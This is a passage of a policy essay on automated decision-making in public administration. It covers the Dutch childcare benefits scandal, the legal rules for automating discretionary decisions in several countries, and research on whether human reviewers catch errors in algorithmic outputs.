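A parent unable to repay could ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly instalments based on what the family could afford. After two years the tax authority stopped actively collecting the remainder, but for another three years it could deduct the debt from benefits and tax refunds. If the mother in the example could afford €50 a month, she would pay €1,200 in instalments.

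The authority refused such a plan if it believed the debt arose through "intent or gross negligence". The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. For the mother in the example, that meant €500 a month, as much as her own contribution for the entire year. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and in principle it never had to stop collecting. She could also lose access to debt counselling because of the "intent or gross negligence" label.

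Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A later review of a sample found it unjustified in 94% of cases by 2020 standards, because officials had not properly recorded the reason, had no clear evidence of intent or gross negligence, or had not explained the decision to the parent. The authority could therefore rarely support this serious accusation, although some of the parents in those cases may not have acted innocently. A common reason for applying the label was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late. Often no second official checked the decision.

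An internal memo of February 2016 proposed automatically applying the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty describes this as the authority's practice. The Tweede Kamer committee recorded only that the division used a threshold, and said that nobody had yet established what had become of the memo. The all-or-nothing approach turned a €200 shortfall into a €12,000 debt, and under such a threshold the size of that debt then counted as a sign of bad faith.

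### 2012–2016: ministers who had doubts but changed nothing

The first warnings concerned De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose customers faced large repayments. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, wanted to collect only the contributions that parents had failed to pay. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery. Weekers's officials told him that the law now left no other option, and he gave way.

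In August 2013 officials at Social Affairs told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full repayment seemed a very heavy penalty for parents who had responded to advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing it was illegal. At the end of 2014 the tax authority's own officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, agreed and offered to speak to Asscher if the two ministries could not settle the matter. Officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the rule, but Wiebes forgot his offer and his staff did not remind him.

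Either ministry could have forced a decision by putting an amendment before its minister, but neither did. Social Affairs was working on a new system that would pay childcare providers directly, and gave little attention to families already in debt under the old one. The government abandoned the new system in April 2018.

### 2017: the legal memo and the ombudsman's report

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the benefits division, sent its management team a memo about CAF 11. The memo set out the division's mistakes and advised it to compensate the parents. The managers decided to investigate each parent further instead, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo. Parliament later received a version without the most important passages, and obtained the full text only after those passages had been read aloud at one of the committee's hearings in 2020.

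In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the CAF 11 families. He criticised the stopping of benefits for a whole group, a practice the Council of State had already condemned, and the very slow handling of objections. He recommended apologies and compensation. The following month Wiebes told Parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called "idiotic".

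Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes that October, apologised only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit, and left them to apply for damages individually. His officials assured him that in 2016 the division had changed how it stopped payments. Because the ombudsman had examined a single case, Snel and his officials could treat it as isolated. Nobody asked at that point whether the team had handled its other investigations the same way.

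The data protection authority had also begun asking questions after a tip-off in April 2017. In July the tax authority wrote to the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits division conceded that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. The nationality indicator had stayed in the model for about fifteen months after the letter. The Australian ombudsman had a similar experience, but the Dutch regulator eventually inspected the division's systems and took statements from staff, so it could check what officials had told it.

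### Objections, incomplete files and the Council of State

A parent who disagreed with a decision first had to object to the benefits division itself. For years, the division handled objections much too slowly and without enough independence from the official who had made the original decision. Dutch law provides for penalty payments when an authority decides late, but these do not settle whether the debt is correct. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing often received no answer, so they could not supply it.

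The committee found that officials sometimes withheld or delayed information to obtain a desired legal or political outcome, including when they prepared court files. This further disadvantaged parents who went to court, because a judge with an incomplete file may see that a parent's paperwork was defective without learning why the division had suspected the parent.

Even a complete file would often not have helped, because until October 2019 the Council of State held that the all-or-nothing approach did not have to satisfy the principle of proportionality. Under that principle, the harm a decision does to a person must not be excessive in relation to its purpose. Each judgment made the approach harder to change, because officials then used this case law, which the division had itself sought, to tell ministers that the law required the approach.

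On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach, although the statute still had no hardship clause. This is strong evidence that its earlier judgments had also been a choice. The committee similarly found that the statute had not compelled such harsh treatment and that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals. In the court's defence, Parliament had omitted the hardship clause and could have added one at any time.

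### 2019: the change of course

Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led the benefits division to re-examine the basis for CAF 11. On 4 June 2019 Snel learned that this basis was too weak and that the division had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. He now wanted to compensate them, but asked an outside committee to advise on how. The government worried about legal risks and the cost of setting a precedent, and hoped that independent advice would be more convincing to parents and Parliament.

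The advice came on 14 November. Until early that month, the tax authority had continued forced collection from parents in similar cases. Snel had agreed to this in the summer and suspended it under pressure from Parliament. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation, and the proportionate rule took effect the next day. The recovery operation had not yet begun for most other parents.

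The division can still set a benefit at nil. The Dutch government (2022) reported that the division had done so in 4,500 cases for 2020 because it could not establish that the family had used any childcare. That is a much better reason than a missing €200, provided the division has seriously tried to find out.

### What the official inquiries found

The committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed Parliament and the government for the harsh legislation, the Ministry of Finance for treating the benefit as a mass process, the Ministry of Social Affairs for neglecting its responsibility, and the administrative courts for their case law. The cabinet called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government, and the government referred back to that phrase in 2024.

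In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance a total of €2.75 million. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three violations:

- keeping records of Dutch people's dual nationality without needing them, from January 2016 to June 2020;
- using nationality in the risk model, from March 2016 to October 2018;
- using nationality to look for organised fraud, from January 2016 to February 2019.

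It considered the second and third discriminatory as well as unnecessary. The minister had accepted the findings.

A second parliamentary committee examined Dutch anti-fraud policy as a whole and asked why such a scandal could happen. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), appeared in February 2024. In the debate on the report, the committee told the Tweede Kamer that the title refers to all three branches of the state. In a speech on receiving the report, the Speaker said that there had been warning signs but nobody had acted on them (Tweede Kamer, 2024). In *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, the member of Parliament Stultiens (2024) cited the committee's conclusion that another such scandal could happen tomorrow and asked why preventing it was taking so long.

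### How much the algorithm contributed

The case has become a standard example of harm by algorithm. The Parliament Magazine titled its article *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to the model's design, but Amnesty's full report calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

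The evidence better supports the modest claim. The division had chosen the all-or-nothing approach by 2009 and was already stopping benefits for groups of parents before it introduced the model in 2013. At 100 files a month, staff would have received about 8,400 files from the model between 2013 and 2019, whereas at least 25,000 people received the label of intent or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019. This comparison is rough because the monthly figure may not have held throughout, and the division also described checking every file that scored above 0.8, which sets no upper limit on the number of files.

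The repayment rule did far more than the risk score to determine how badly a family suffered. Without the model, the mother with the €200 shortfall would still owe €12,000 if the division stopped payments to everyone at her nursery. If the division used the model but applied a proportionate repayment rule, she might wait for her money while an official examined the file, and would then owe €192.

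The algorithm still mattered. The 2020 committee said little about it because risk profiles were outside its remit, so the committee's emphasis on statute and courts does not indicate how important the model was. The model also made foreign parents more likely to be checked, which harmed them even if the check found nothing. It learned from the division's past judgments, so if officials had classed applications as incorrect because of trivial defects, it would have learned to give higher risk scores to families likely to have such defects, whether or not they were dishonest.

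Political pressure came before all of this and made each part worse. Coalition agreements in 2010 and 2012 called for tougher action on fraud, and the first also cut the tax authority's budget. In 2013 Weekers warned Parliament that stricter checks could affect honest people, for example by delaying their payments. Later that year, a committee of ministers under Prime Minister Mark Rutte told Parliament that honest mistakes differed from fraud and that the government should act proportionately. But the division's campaign was already well under way, and the committee did not discuss it specifically. Rutte later acknowledged that the committee's emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could overstep limits.

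The wish to automate also shaped the scandal nearly a decade before the risk model existed. In 2004, the government rejected the hardship clause to keep a system of mass payments running smoothly. As a result, an official who opened a flagged file in 2016 and found that a mother had made an honest mistake had no general power to make an exception for her.

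## Deciding what may be automated and who is responsible

An authority that plans an automated system decides in advance how much judgement its officials can use, as the Dutch government did in 2004. Before switching the system on, the authority needs to know whether the law allows a machine to make the decision, whether the decision involves discretion, and which official will be responsible for the outcome.

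### Legal authority for a machine to decide

Statutes usually give a power to a minister, a department head or an agency. If a computer cancels a benefit and no official takes part, the recipient can argue that nobody who held the power used it. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts the federal government's bills and publishes guidance for agencies that want new legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that an agency needs express authority from Parliament if its system will itself make a decision under a statute. The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) on a disability insurance bill says that a program generally does not need such authority if it only assists an official, for example by doing calculations or recommending an outcome.

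By 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, complains that Parliament added them one at a time, many without safeguards. The main social security statute contains one of these provisions. It lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats each decision as the head's own. The provision was in force throughout Robodebt, but it could not allow an average income to count as proof of a debt, because the computer had no wider powers than the official it replaced.

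Ferrari Zumbini's *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that most have no general law authorising public bodies to automate decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has had a section on fully automated decisions since 2017, but even this allows them only where another legal provision permits them. Austria's Constitutional Court requires a specific law that attributes the decision to the competent authority and dispenses with the official's signature. In Britain, by contrast, public bodies may use algorithms in their ordinary work unless this breaches human rights law, data protection law or the standards that courts apply in judicial review. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right not to be subject to significant decisions based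 solely on automated processing, with an exception where national law authorises them and provides safeguards.

The stricter approach forces a government to defend a system in Parliament before it harms anyone, but it covers only full automation. In the Dutch case, a rule like Germany's would have covered the applications that the risk model scored as low-risk, which went through automatically. It would have missed the flagged applications, where an official took part and families lost their money.

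### Recognising discretion

Brennan and colleagues imagine two benefits. The first goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database, so a computer can check entitlement at least as accurately as a clerk. The second goes to citizens who would be at risk of poverty without it, so someone has to judge how likely they would be to fall into poverty.

German law does not allow full automation of the second benefit, because it permits full automation only when a decision leaves no room for discretion or assessment. Finland's 2023 rules are similar. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) explain in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* that a Finnish authority may automate a decision only if it needs no case-by-case consideration or an official has already completed that consideration. People must also have written all the rules, so a machine-learning system may help an official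 but may not decide alone. German law does not restrict the technology in this way.

Spain's national statute sets no comparable limit, but the region of Aragon prohibits automated decisions that depend on subjective criteria. Hungary also excludes cases between parties with opposing interests from automation. Applicants there who are unhappy with an automatic decision can have the authority re-examine their application in a full procedure.

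Italy's public procurement code encourages authorities to use automated tools when they evaluate tenders. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, read the code as not excluding AI where the authority has discretion. But Law 132 of 2025 permits AI in public administration only to support the person who decides.

Rules that depend on whether a decision involves discretion work only if the agency can recognise discretion. The word "may" is an obvious sign. OPC also lists decisions about whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts", which require judgement even if the consequence then follows automatically. Finnish researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues add that designers can build discretion into the rules without anyone noticing. Suppose an allowance is for people who "live in" a town, and a programmer decides that anyone who spends more than 90 nights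 away no longer lives there. The programmer has then settled for everyone a question that the law left to officials, and a man who spends 91 nights in a hospital elsewhere loses the allowance.

### Fettering: a welfare sanction and a support budget

An official fetters a discretion by applying a fixed rule and refusing to consider whether the case calls for an exception. Courts in Australia, Britain and other common-law countries treat this as unlawful because the official has not made the judgement the legislature asked for. An agency may still have a policy about the usual outcome, provided its officials are genuinely willing to depart from it. Even when an official is involved, the New South Wales Ombudsman, whom Brennan and colleagues quote, considers a system's outputs unlawful if the official no longer exercises genuine discretion in practice.

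If a statute says an agency "may" stop a payment after three missed appointments, software can lawfully count the appointments and send the files to an official. One man might miss three because he ignored the letters, and another because he was caring for his dying mother, as he had told the job centre. If the software stops both payments itself, the agency has fettered its discretion in both cases, even though an official would probably have stopped the first man's payment too. A right of appeal does not fix this, because the statute required a judgement before the payment stopped. Parliament could make the automation lawful by changing "may" to "must", the reverse of its 2022 amendment for Australian job seekers, but officials would then have to stop the second man's payment too.

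A support budget is harder to assess. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for help for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under a model announced in September 2025, an assessor interviews the person and a tool called I-CAN version 6 generates the budget. Staff could previously amend the result, but under the new model they can only ask for another assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency that runs the scheme said the system was not automated, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues rightly reply that human involvement reduces automation only if the person involved has real power over the outcome.

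Suppose two women give identical answers and the tool sets each a budget of A$80,000. One woman's husband, who turns her in bed at night, has injured his back. If the tool has no question about a carer's health, reassessing her will produce the same figure.

Whether this is fettering depends on what the statute requires the agency to decide. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes an amendment under which the agency, when deciding which supports are "reasonable and necessary", must now consider the risk of harm to family carers. If nobody may change the budget figure, the agency cannot take that risk into account. If the statute instead defines the budget as whatever an approved method produces, the agency has no discretion to fetter, and the woman can only challenge the method. A government can therefore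 remove the legal problem by rewriting the statute, without making her budget any more suitable.

### Australia's 2026 law on automating judgement

The disability insurance bill introduced on 14 May 2026 proposed to let the agency's chief executive use computer programs for "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed discretionary decisions to be automated.

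The chief executive must first authorise the program in writing and then issue a standard operating procedure. This is a decision tree that lists circumstances objective enough for a computer to detect and gives each a fixed outcome. In the government's outline, circumstances A to D always lead to a yes, E to H always lead to a no, and a case that fits none of them goes to an official. In the government's example, the program approves a claim for inexpensive equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. Otherwise an official decides.

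The referral protects people who fit none of the listed circumstances, but not someone who fits one of them and has a further reason that the procedure does not mention. Suppose the procedure always refuses a second replacement hearing aid within a year. If a woman loses hers in a house fire, the program refuses her claim and no official sees it. The same gap in an automatic approval may cost public money, but it does not leave anyone without a hearing aid. This is a good reason to adopt the exception Brennan and colleagues proposed, which would let an agency automate discretion only where doing so clearly benefits the person. They had complained that every example in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version includes the equipment approval, but the outline still allows automatic refusals.

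They also objected to how widely the power could spread. The minister can add provisions to the list of those open to automation. Parliament can strike down an addition, but not the operating procedure. Only the chief executive can use the new power to replace a wrong automated decision, and the chief executive has no duty to consider requests to do so. Brennan and colleagues expect backlogs, since staff who notice a mistake cannot use that power themselves. The government answers that existing rights of review continue as if the chief executive had made the decision personally.

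Parliament left the proposal largely intact. According to the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the House of Representatives added two requirements on 1 July: a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review of the whole reform in 2029. Seven days gives disability groups time to read an arrangement, but hardly enough to get it changed. The government's summary of the Senate amendments of 18 August lists none on automation. According to the Australian Government's *Introduction into parliament*, Parliament passed the bill the next day and it became law on 20 August.

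Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a competing bill on 7 September. It would generally prevent federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

### The official who answers for the outcome

OPC advises that a statute authorising automated decisions must name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister, the department head or the chief executive. OPC also allows the statute to name the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity, which fits poorly with the requirement for a natural person. The approach helps people who want to appeal, because the agency cannot claim that nobody made the decision. But the department head has not seen the case and may never have read the rules in the software.

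Finland considered this kind of solution and rejected it. The immigration service proposed making only the manager of its services liable for automated decisions, but the Constitutional Law Committee of the Finnish Parliament called this arrangement formal and artificial. The Parliamentary Ombudsman objected on similar grounds when the tax administration assigned all liability to "process owners". Finland's constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for their official acts.

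The 2023 legislation requires an authority to record who prepares an automated procedure, who makes decisions about it and who controls its quality. The authority must also document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful. Employees without civil-servant status bear the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work.

Spain requires something similar of organisations rather than individuals. Under Article 41 of its Law 40/2015, an authority must designate in advance the body or bodies that will specify, program, maintain and supervise an automated system, and the body that will answer for its decisions on appeal. Italy's Law 132/2025 leaves sole responsibility with the person who takes the decision. This is simple for the citizen, but it could make caseworkers answer for faults in a system they did not choose and could not inspect. The Dutch officials who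 received flagged files without the reasons for the score were in that position.

Finland's approach deals best with faults in the system itself, because it identifies the people who could have prevented them. In the British travel-data project, a record like Finland's should have shown who had to approve moving the pay-record check to the end of the process. Finland's approach would also work alongside a clause like Australia's, which tells people whose decision to appeal. Australia's clause did not prevent Robodebt, and Finland's rules are too recent to have faced a comparable test.

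### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches duties to certain uses of AI. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, list the high-risk areas that matter to public bodies:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- access to essential public services;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
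- justice and democratic processes.

In benefits, the Act covers systems that authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. In migration, it covers systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

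The Dutch risk model would probably have counted as high-risk under the Act, but Robodebt's averaging software probably would not. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and the software only carried out a calculation people had specified. A related gap, identified by Kastanas and Pavlidis, is that a system outside the listed areas does not become high-risk merely because its consequences are severe.

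Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must then follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data are relevant, and monitor how the system performs. If necessary, it must suspend use and report serious incidents.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas listed above, so as of December 2026 they do not yet bind public bodies. For systems already on the market or in use before the new date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Act's bans, such as those on certain kinds of biometric classification, have applied since February 2025. For most benefit and immigration systems, national administrative law and the GDPR are the main protection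 for now.

### A "human reserve"

Some Spanish and Italian lawyers argue for a "human reserve", a set of decisions that the law keeps for people however capable machines become. Italy's 2025 law, for example, requires judges to interpret the law and assess the evidence themselves, and doctors to make the clinical decisions.

One argument for reserving some decisions for people is that rules are always incomplete. Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, takes this argument from Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of front-line public workers. Nurses and social workers use judgement because every client is different, and without it an assessment can respond only to what the tool allows for. Davy also warns of "agency laundering", in which officials distance themselves from a painful decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Another argument is that even if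 the software were always accurate, a person about to lose essential support should be able to put their case to someone who could decide otherwise. Chaney similarly writes in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that Australians want human services "to involve some humanity".

The main reply is that human discretion is slow and uneven. Hungarian law gives an authority 24 hours for an automatic decision and 60 days for a full procedure, though much of that difference is because the automatic cases are easier.

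One dispute about unevenness concerns an Australian tool that sorts older people into eight classes of funding for help at home. Assessors may override it only in a few predefined circumstances, and by March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has defended the tool and says A$4 billion was wrongly allocated under the previous system. Davy accepts that this may be true but says people still need to be able to understand and contest the new results. The figure also depends on how the government defined a correct allocation. If it used the new tool's classifications as the standard, the comparison assumes the tool is right.

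The objection about speed is strongest against a wide reserve that would have officials confirm birth dates and approve routine claims. It is much weaker against a reserve limited to adverse decisions that depend on a person's circumstances, especially if automating routine cases gives officials more time for difficult ones. The objection about unevenness is harder to answer, because even a narrow reserve relies on officials to judge well, and Dutch officials often accused parents of intent or gross negligence without justification.

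## Making human review of individual decisions effective

A law that reserves a decision for an official protects people only if the official can notice a wrong output and change it. Otherwise the decision is fully automated in practice, even if an official signs it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a system proposes to stop a man's disability payment because a database lists him as working full time. He lost the job in March, but his employer never reported it. An official has to confirm the proposal before it takes effect.

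The official needs authority to keep the payment going. If the official can only run the assessment again, as with the Australian disability budgets, the computer still determines the outcome. The official also needs information from outside the system. A screen that repeats the database entry will always support the proposal, whereas the man's dismissal letter could expose the mistake. Knowing why the system proposed to stop the payment also helps. The Dutch officials who could not see what had raised a family's risk score did not know what to check.

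Finding the letter takes time, and the clerk in the invented city, who had four hundred flags to clear in a day, could spend about a minute on each. Training matters too, because a reviewer who knows that employers often forget to report departures will look for the letter.

Finally, disagreeing with the system should take the official no more effort than agreeing. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a tired official will accept it. An agency has good reason to record why its staff depart from the system, but it can ask for a short reason whether they agree or disagree.

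### The legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines issued in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an agency cannot avoid this restriction by having someone merely approve the system's output. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

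The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. Under that reading, the woman would have been left without an explanation of her score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

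For a public authority, the main question under the judgment is how far the score determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. A score that only queues a file for a real investigation probably falls outside Article 22, while one that leads to refusal in nearly every case probably falls within it. The Dutch risk model lies somewhere between, since a high score triggered a check by an official and could also suspend the family's payments. The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong.

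The AI Act addresses human oversight through system design and staffing. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time for review is only implied, as part of "support". These articles do not yet apply in the main high-risk areas. They require that overseers be able to override the system, but they do not require evidence that overseers use this ability well.

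Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions. Unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them comment, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. This weakens protection in one respect, but it also gives agencies less reason to add a token reviewer, because they can now usually admit that a decision is automated without making it unlawful.

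*Automated administrative decisions and due process*, by Ferrari Zumbini, compares legal systems and finds that human oversight is among the safeguards they share. It also raises the problem of keeping that oversight from becoming merely symbolic. A statute can give reviewers authority and training, but whether they then catch mistakes is an empirical question.

### Evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes

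Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 documents on human oversight, 23 of them laws or bills, with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight worked, and those that did usually expressed doubts. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe and by letting agencies and software companies shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff.

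Later experiments have given more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, report three from the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts using predictions of the teachers' performance, which other evidence in the file contradicted. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias.

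That finding does not show that people review predictions well, because someone who trusts every prediction too much, whatever its source, shows no bias in this design. In the second experiment, members of the public followed the advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness may fade.

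In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) gave 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations for hiring or lending. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers identified a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

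The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from real casework. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

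Differences in the kind of mistake probably explain much of this disagreement. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so a low score for a child in obvious danger looked odd. Discrimination is much harder to see in one file. A personnel officer who reads a plausible recommendation to reject one woman cannot tell from it that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Reviewing individual cases can therefore catch factual errors under good conditions, but it is a poor defence against bias that shows only across many cases.

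In the 2025 study *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Training also has limits. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% among those who received error-free advice and 73% among those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. The trial was small and did not involve officials, but few benefit offices give staff 20 hours of training on a tool's weaknesses.

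### The override test

An agency can test its reviewers by comparing the number of outputs they override with the number it expects to be wrong. Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases and the agency knows that 5% of its outputs are wrong. About 50 people will face a wrong decision unless staff correct it. If staff override only 10 outputs, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors and missed at least 40.

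The true result may be worse, because some overrides are mistakes. If 6 of the 10 overrides corrected an error and 4 spoiled a correct output, 44 of the original errors remain and the staff have added 4 new ones. A thousand human checks have then reduced the error rate from 5% to 4.8%.

The test depends on the error rate. Ten overrides would be far too few if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, but could mean that staff caught every error if it is wrong in 1%. A high number of overrides is not enough either, since staff who override 60 outputs may have picked the wrong 60. To estimate the error rate, experienced officials need to re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer, because automation bias could otherwise affect the estimate too.

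From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from work, could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), written for the digital rights group Panoptykon.

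That is about 6 changes per 1,000 people. If the system had been wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks would have missed at least 44 errors per 1,000. Nobody knew the actual error rate, but for the clerks to have caught even half of the errors, it could have been no higher than about 1.2%. That would be remarkable accuracy for a short questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation rather than a statute determined which data the job centres collected.

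A larger number of overrides can mislead in the same way. Spanish police accept about 95% of their software's ratings of the danger facing victims of domestic violence. The 5% they reject could reflect careful or careless review, depending on how often the software is wrong.

### Australia's aged care tool: how assessors lost the override

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for nursing, cleaning and other help for older people who live at home. An assessor questions the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts people into eight funding classes. Its algorithm classifies them by what they can do, how well they manage with the help they already have, and any complications that increase their needs. A second official, the assessment delegate, then formally makes the decision.

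Early versions left room for judgement. Assessors could override the result in a 2022 trial in which actors played the older people, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report of a Senate hearing. In 2023 the health department used the tool in 22,002 real assessments to collect data for the funding classes, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and said their work did not cover whether the system could replace that person. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding.

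In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government nevertheless decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that guidance for assessors still allowed overrides in May 2025. But the manual of 1 November 2025 forbade them for ongoing home support. Assessors may still depart from the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care.

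Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that it told the organisations employing the assessors that if the tool recommended level 5, the assessor had to accept it. The department said it would monitor use of the override button and address improper use when managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. When staff asked how they could know the algorithm was right, the prepared answer was that it drew on more than 22,000 assessments.

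The department had a serious reason for wanting less discretion. Under the old programme, assessors approved the highest of four funding levels in roughly 20% to 25% of cases nationally, but in as many as 60% in some parts of the country. Officials told the Senate that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. A binding formula removes that variation as long as assessors answer the questions in the same way, but it also applies any fault it contains to everyone.

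The assessors have much of what an effective reviewer needs, but they lack authority. They are trained, they speak to the person (by telephone in about 24% of assessments), and a complex assessment can take three hours. They can describe an unusual difficulty in a free-text box, but the algorithm does not use this text, which affects only the support plan they write after the funding is fixed. An official said that the delegate's role is to check whether the assessor has completed the tool properly. This check can catch a wrong answer about whether a woman can climb stairs, but it cannot help her if all her answers are correct and the tool has no question about her most serious problem. Officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

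### Review requests and the ombudsman's inquiry

Older people and their families made 989 requests for review between the tool becoming mandatory and early June 2026. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, compares this with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to 140. The start of a large new programme would probably have increased disputes anyway, but hardly by that much.

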